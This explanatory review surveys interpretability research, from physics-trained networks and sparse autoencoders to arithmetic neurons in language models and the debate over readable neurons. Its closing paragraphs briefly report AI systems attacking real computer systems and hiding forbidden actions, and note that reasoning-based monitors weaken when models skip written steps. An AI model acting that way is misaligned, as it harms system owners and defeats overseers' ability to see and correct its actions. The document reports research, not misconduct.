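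They first tested whether the network's output obeyed the law. They took recordings of people walking and multiplied the motion towards or away from the radar by a factor $\alpha$, leaving the sideways motion unchanged. Under the law, the average frequency shift should also be multiplied by $\alpha$. For the main score, they used factors between −1.16 and 1.16, because larger ones would produce speeds that the radar cannot measure. The network scored 0.988, where 1 means perfect agreement with the law. Changing only the sideways motion had little effect, as the law requires. They also tried factors from −2 to 2, but the network no longer followed the law closely outside the original range, perhaps because the radar can't measure such speeds, because the training data didn't include them, or both.

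Chen and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible. The network has 18 components, some of them attention heads (units that each draw information from selected other positions) and the rest small feedforward networks. The researchers ran the network on the original motion but replaced the activations of selected components with those produced by the altered motion. Replacing the activations of nine components reproduced 91% of the score, while replacing only those of the other nine hardly changed the output. Seven of the nine important components are in the part of the network that compares moments in time.

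Before the network compares different moments, a probe finds almost no information about speed ($R^2$ of 0.019). Probes of individual important heads also find little (at most 0.213), but a probe of these heads together reaches 0.761. Changing only where the heads attended preserved much more of the Doppler response than changing only what they passed on. Chen and colleagues think the network estimates speed by comparing positions at different moments, using short gaps for fast motion and longer ones for slow motion.

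This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the interventions connect particular components to the law. But an explanation that involves half the network is not very compact, and the account of how the network selects the interval is still an interpretation. The method also needs someone to supply the law. The researchers tested one linear law in one small network and changed speeds across the whole body at once.

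A connection between a component and a physical quantity may also hold only under some conditions. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about 3,000 parameters to satisfy a simple equation of fluid flow. For each of seven quantities, they found the layer that had the greatest effect when altered. Only two quantities kept the same layer in a later part of the training period, and only one did beyond it. Some of these shifts may be chance, since the chosen layer sometimes ranked first in only about a quarter of 100 trials. The result for viscosity was clearer, with one layer ranking first in 69 trials. But altering that layer usually moved the output in the opposite direction to a change in viscosity, so a strong effect doesn't prove that a layer represents the quantity.

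### What sparse features could not explain

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter network that predicts 19 kinds of physical system, from ordinary fluids to plasmas. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) investigates what Walrus represents when it predicts a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into vortices.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer in the middle of Walrus. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one. This one described 2,816 activations with 32 active features at a time, chosen from 22,528.

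Nobody could inspect that many features by hand, so they ranked the features by how closely each one's total activity followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. But about 10% of all the features passed the threshold for significance, so enstrophy did little to narrow the search. The threshold may also have been too low, because they set it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. Shuffling destroys any gradual trend, but in a real simulation any two quantities that drift steadily will be correlated.

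Some features formed recognisable patterns. For example, feature 8245 was active in the same bands of fluid early in two simulations with different fluid properties. This similarity disappeared at later steps, and features did not respond consistently to vortices of similar shape. In a third simulation, even the top-ranked features showed no coherent pattern.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether Walrus lacks a stable representation of the flow or whether their method failed to find it. They examined only one layer, and the autoencoder itself may introduce spurious patterns. Walrus's single-step predictions looked right to the eye, but in the main example they contained too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones. The researchers looked for a connection between such errors and the autoencoder's features, but the relationship remained unclear. They did not alter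 features to see whether the predictions changed, so even the clear patterns show only what the activations contain.

### Susceptibilities

Physicists often study a material by changing its surroundings slightly. The magnetic susceptibility of a piece of iron, for example, measures how much its magnetisation changes when the external magnetic field changes a little. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) measure how a network would respond to a small change in its training data.

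Let $h$ be a number that controls the data, such as a temperature, and let $\phi(w)$ be the error on some chosen examples of a network with parameters $w$. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes with $h$. The average covers many parameter settings close to the trained network, with more weight on those that fit the data well. Nobody has to retrain the network to estimate it, because

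$$\chi\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_w\!\left(\phi(w),\,\frac{\partial L^h(w)}{\partial h}\right),$$

where $L^h$ is the average error on data with the setting $h$, and the covariance measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together across those nearby settings.

Hitchcock and colleagues first applied this to percolation, the study of when connected paths form through a random material. They trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which an unbroken path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. The number $h$ sets how readily squares are filled. Most squares don't affect whether a path exists, so they isolated the contribution of critical squares, which must be filled for the path to continue. This part of the susceptibility was largest when $h$ was small. They took this to mean that sparse grids are the best examples for learning about paths.

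They tested this by retraining the network. With more sparse grids in the training data, it learned to make connected paths sooner, and with more dense grids it took longer. Simpler measures, such as the error or the size of its gradient, indicated this result less clearly. So did the susceptibility for all squares, which mostly showed how evenly the network had adapted to the different values of $h$.

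Their other experiment used round particles that fall and collide in a box. These data have no natural setting to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by giving more or less weight to states with large collision forces. They measured how the error responded to this weighting, its susceptibility, when only the attention heads could vary, since the heads carry information from one particle to another. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, meaning that more collisions would have raised the error. It turned negative at about the time the network's predictions for colliding particles improved rapidly. The susceptibility for the whole network stayed flat.

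In this case, the researchers could also see the improvement directly from the error on colliding particles. The susceptibility added evidence that the attention heads were involved, but it doesn't show how they calculate the result of a collision. The susceptibility also depended on choosing collision force as the quantity to vary. The researchers have not systematically tested how much the estimates depend on the sampling method's settings.

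## How much of this works on large language models?

Newton's law of gravitation has nine inputs, the most of any equation in AI Feynman's main benchmark. A mid-sized language model represents each token as about 4,096 activations, and each layer computes a function of all of them. More computing time alone would not let AI Feynman handle such a function, because some of its tests would no longer make sense.

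### From nine inputs to 4,096

AI Feynman tests pairs of variables and two-way splits, and its second version also tests groups of three. With $n$ variables there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^{n-1}-1$ two-way splits.

| Inputs | Pairs | Triples | Two-way splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 84 | 255 |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion | $2^{4095}-1$ |

The first version checks each pair for four kinds of combination. If it uses only 100 data points and can run the layer 1,000 times a second, checking the pairs would take 39 days. If each triple took as long to check as a pair, checking the triples would take about 145 years. More processors would shorten both times, but no computer could try every split, because the number of splits has 1,233 digits.

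Calculus offers a way to avoid trying every split. If $f=g(u)+h(w)$, the rate at which $f$ changes with a variable in $u$ does not depend on any variable in $w$, so

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u_i\,\partial w_j}=0.$$

A program can calculate this derivative for every pair of variables and draw a line between two variables wherever the result isn't zero. A group of variables with no lines to the rest is a separate part of the sum. For a product, the program takes the logarithm first. Checking every pair requires 8.4 million derivatives at each data point, which is feasible.

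A single false line can hide a split between two groups of variables. With 2,048 variables in each group, about 4.2 million pairs cross between them. If noise creates a false line for one pair in a million, about four false lines will join the groups. A looser tolerance would remove those lines but might also erase weak connections that are real. Ibata and colleagues found that the second derivatives of ordinary networks were too inaccurate for this kind of test, even on the Feynman equations.

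Dimensional analysis wouldn't help, because activations have no units. Every entry in AI Feynman's table of units would be zero, so every combination of variables would be unit-free and the program couldn't remove any variables.

Symmetry tests are hard to apply to a language model's tokens and activations. A token's number is only its place in a vocabulary list, so adding 1 to the numbers for "black" and "cat" gives two unrelated entries. Activations vary continuously, so a program could add the same amount to two of them, but the result may be a combination that no text ever produces. Training doesn't prepare the model for such combinations, so testing them reveals little about how it handles text.

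There may also be no short formula to find. Newton's law, written as 29 symbols from an alphabet of 20, takes about 125 bits. But a language model also stores facts that don't follow from one another. If it stores the birth years of 100,000 people, at 7 bits each, the list takes 700,000 bits in any notation. A formula for the whole model would have to contain that list and many others like it.

### Ten phrases at a time

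In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) studied a narrower question, how a model's answer depends on a few parts of one prompt. They chose ten words or phrases in each of 100 prompts and hid every possible subset of the ten by replacing the embeddings with a neutral one, which gave 1,024 versions of each prompt. For each version, they recorded the log odds of the model's predicted next token, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

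They then wrote these outputs as a sum of logical rules:

$$h(x')=\sum_S I_S^{\rm and}\,[\text{all of }S\text{ visible}]+\sum_S I_S^{\rm or}\,[\text{any of }S\text{ visible}].$$

Here $x'$ is one version of the prompt, $S$ is a set of phrases, each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each $I$ is the size of an effect.

In a made-up example, a prompt has two chosen words, "not" and "good". The output is 0 when both are hidden, −1 when only "not" is visible, 3 when only "good" is visible, and −3 when both are visible. The words' separate effects, −1 and 3, add up to 2, so the AND effect of the pair must be −5 to bring the total to −3. That effect belongs to the phrase "not good", whose meaning neither word has alone.

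Ten phrases have 1,024 subsets, so the AND effects alone provide 1,024 adjustable numbers for 1,024 outputs and can always match them exactly. Such a match therefore proves nothing, but Zhang and colleagues found that most of the effects are negligible. The average number of important effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, and the 100 largest reproduced the outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997. The models included language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, image classifiers and a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. The fitting method favours small effects, which encourages a short list of important ones, but it also has to match every output to within a small tolerance.

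Zhang and colleagues present a proof that such sparsity should be common. It assumes that the model's confidence, averaged over all the ways to show $k$ of the $n$ phrases, rises as $k$ increases, and that successive steps in this rise differ in size by at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$. Both assumptions are plausible for a model that uses its input well, though a prompt with misleading phrases could violate the first.

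The proof then counts effects by dividing up their total size. If only effects larger than $\epsilon$ matter, and all the effects together have size $T$, at most $T/\epsilon$ of them can matter. The averages do not reveal $T$, however, because positive and negative effects cancel in them. They reveal only a smaller total, $M$, which adds together all effects of the same type and number of phrases before ignoring their signs. The limit is therefore

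$$U=\frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the total size that survives the cancellation.

The two assumptions allow $\eta$ to be tiny. Suppose that 20 pairs of phrases each have an AND effect of 1 and another 20 pairs each have an effect of −1. These 40 effects cancel in the average over all pairs, so the confidence curve can be as smooth as it would be without them, even though the list of effects is long. Zhang and colleagues measured $\eta$ instead of deriving it. In language models it exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of samples and averaged 0.376. In image classifiers the figures were 86.9% and 0.247. Their values for $M$ also come from 10,000 randomly generated confidence curves. They report the 95th percentile, so some curves exceed it. The theory explains sparsity when cancellation is limited, but the evidence that it is limited comes from experiment.

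Other results suggest that the simplest effects capture something real about the data. When Zhang's team gave two language models the same prompts, the models shared more of the effects that involved one or two phrases than of the more complicated ones. The team also trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a data set. Effects found in both copies made up over 70% of the total size of the single-patch effects in one copy, compared with about 33% for six-patch effects. Effects with many patches grew mainly while the network was overfitting. These results fit Lin and colleagues' expectation that only a few variables interact at a time in natural data, though they were writing about Hamiltonians.

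The rules describe how the output changes when phrases in one prompt are hidden. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules aren't equivalent to the full function. The rules also don't show which neurons produce the effects. Testing every combination of 100 phrases would mean running about $10^{30}$ versions of the prompt.

### Circles for months and a helix for numbers

Symmetry becomes useful again if we look for it in a model's training text. Small networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as points on circles, and a language model could represent words for months the same way without any training in arithmetic.

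Suppose that how often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Moving both forward by one month then leaves the frequency the same, which is a symmetry of the language. The four seasons make a smaller example. Give each pair a score for how strongly they are associated: 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Simple word-embedding models learn a vector for each word, so that multiplying two vectors together (their dot product) approximates such a score. For spring, summer, autumn and winter, the vectors

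$$(1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(-1,0),\quad(0,-1)$$

match every score exactly, and they are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

For 12 months, any score that depends only on the gap $d$ is a sum of waves:

$$s(d)=\sum_k\lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}.$$

Since $\cos(a-b)=\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b$, a model can produce any wave with a positive $\lambda_k$ by giving month $m$ the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\right).$$

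If the association weakens gradually as the gap grows, the slowest wave, $k=1$, is usually the largest, and the months lie around the circle in order. Real text breaks the symmetry somewhat. December, for example, appears in many sentences about Christmas that have no equivalent for May. The argument also explains why a circle might form, but not whether a model uses it.

Ordinary whole numbers don't wrap around, but their last digits do. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, can represent both properties by giving the number $n$ the coordinates

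$$\left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right).$$

To add 27 and 15, a model could add the first coordinates to get the approximate size of the answer. It could also add the rotations, which are seven tenths and five tenths of a turn. Their sum is two tenths past a full turn, so the last digit is 2. If the size estimate only places the answer between 38 and 47, the last digit narrows it to 42.

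Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that language models add numbers by rotation on a helix. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, mention this geometric account among several rivals and investigate a different one, the "bag of heuristics". In this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within some range, an answer with a particular remainder, or two equal inputs. Together these neurons favour the right answer, though none of them does the sum alone.

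The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. To find the important neurons, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the important neurons for the three formats overlapped most when the researchers compared the top 50 to 100 in each of the later layers. Including lower-ranked neurons reduced the overlap.

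The researchers then found calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the model using a different circuit for each format.

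The percentage may overstate what the result shows about the calculation. By the time the successful run reaches these layers, a probe can already read the answer from it, so the copied activations may simply supply the answer. In that case, the result would still show that the later layers use a common code for answers in all three formats, but it wouldn't show that the copied neurons computed the answer. When Naganna and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons were sufficient for arithmetic, they also left the attention heads and all the earlier layers intact.

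The helix and the heuristics could describe the same calculation. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 2 could be detecting one position around the helix, and one that responds to answers between 38 and 47 could be detecting a stretch along it. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would need to find cases where they predict different mistakes.

### Are the neurons already readable?

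In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes a much broader claim, arguing that most neurons in large language models have a meaning people can recognise. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Many researchers had concluded otherwise, because neurons often respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons if those concepts rarely occur together. Superposition is the main reason researchers train sparse autoencoders. Cammarata had helped establish this view, partly through work on a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

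Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. A neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If you look only at the end of training, these responses look like separate functions. Cammarata calls the pattern recursive generalisation, because the range of things the neuron responds to grows in related directions, as a branch puts out smaller branches.

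The essay also reports a more controlled comparison. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model that contained the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but changed its design to help deep layers learn. He then judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If these judgments are right, the model's neurons were hard to read largely because of its design, not because it had too few of them.

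The essay's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

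In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. When Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 of these neurons with newer tools, about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but changing the definition of "one main meaning" could shift the figure much further. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of meanings it has depends on how strong a response must be to count. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on a single score.

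Even with the V-shape neuron, people could disagree about whether it has one job or two. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a revision of 30 October, which clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they have the V shape in common.

Someone who looks long enough for a link between several things will often find one, so a better test of a description is whether it predicts the neuron's response to new text. One of Cammarata's examples passes a small test of this kind. A neuron that responded mostly to "pr" also responded to encoded web addresses that looked meaningless but contained "pr" words when Cammarata decoded them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical paper, describes neurons as both predictable and easy to describe. It also compares them with random directions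 in the activations, which is important for checking whether neurons are special or a good tool can find a plausible description for anything.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked out how a small transformer adds on circles, was less impressed. Nanda called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also objected that even if people understand much of what a neuron does, they can't easily rule out that it does something else in combination with others. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

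The scaling problem recurs here because GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and labelling each neuron is not enough to show what each pair does. Cammarata expects a network's size to help, because each neuron that people understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each answer in a crossword limits the rest. That could speed up the search for explanations, but a network lacks the known grid and single solution that let a crossword solver know when the puzzle is finished.

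Another approach is to test how many neurons a prediction needs. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the most active neurons in each layer and set the others to zero. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token through a few chosen subnetworks called experts. It also has one additional expert that processes every token, which they left unchanged. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

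*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. As models grow, individual neurons may become easier to read, while a full explanation of any one prediction becomes longer. A small rise in average loss could also hide a large change in some rare behaviour, which is the kind of case that worries Nanda.

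Other critics doubted how much had changed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible if they measure different things, just as a person can know what most words in a book mean and still not follow the argument.

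Two of the largest research teams had meanwhile stopped making a complete explanation their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to break networks into understandable components and describe how these work together, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

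This is partly because a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly because the need for quick results has grown. Researchers can often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this works less well if the model can solve problems without writing the steps down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems without written steps than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

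A partial answer can be enough for such an investigation. Anthropic's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text than explaining every component, and the company already runs monitors based on these tools. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
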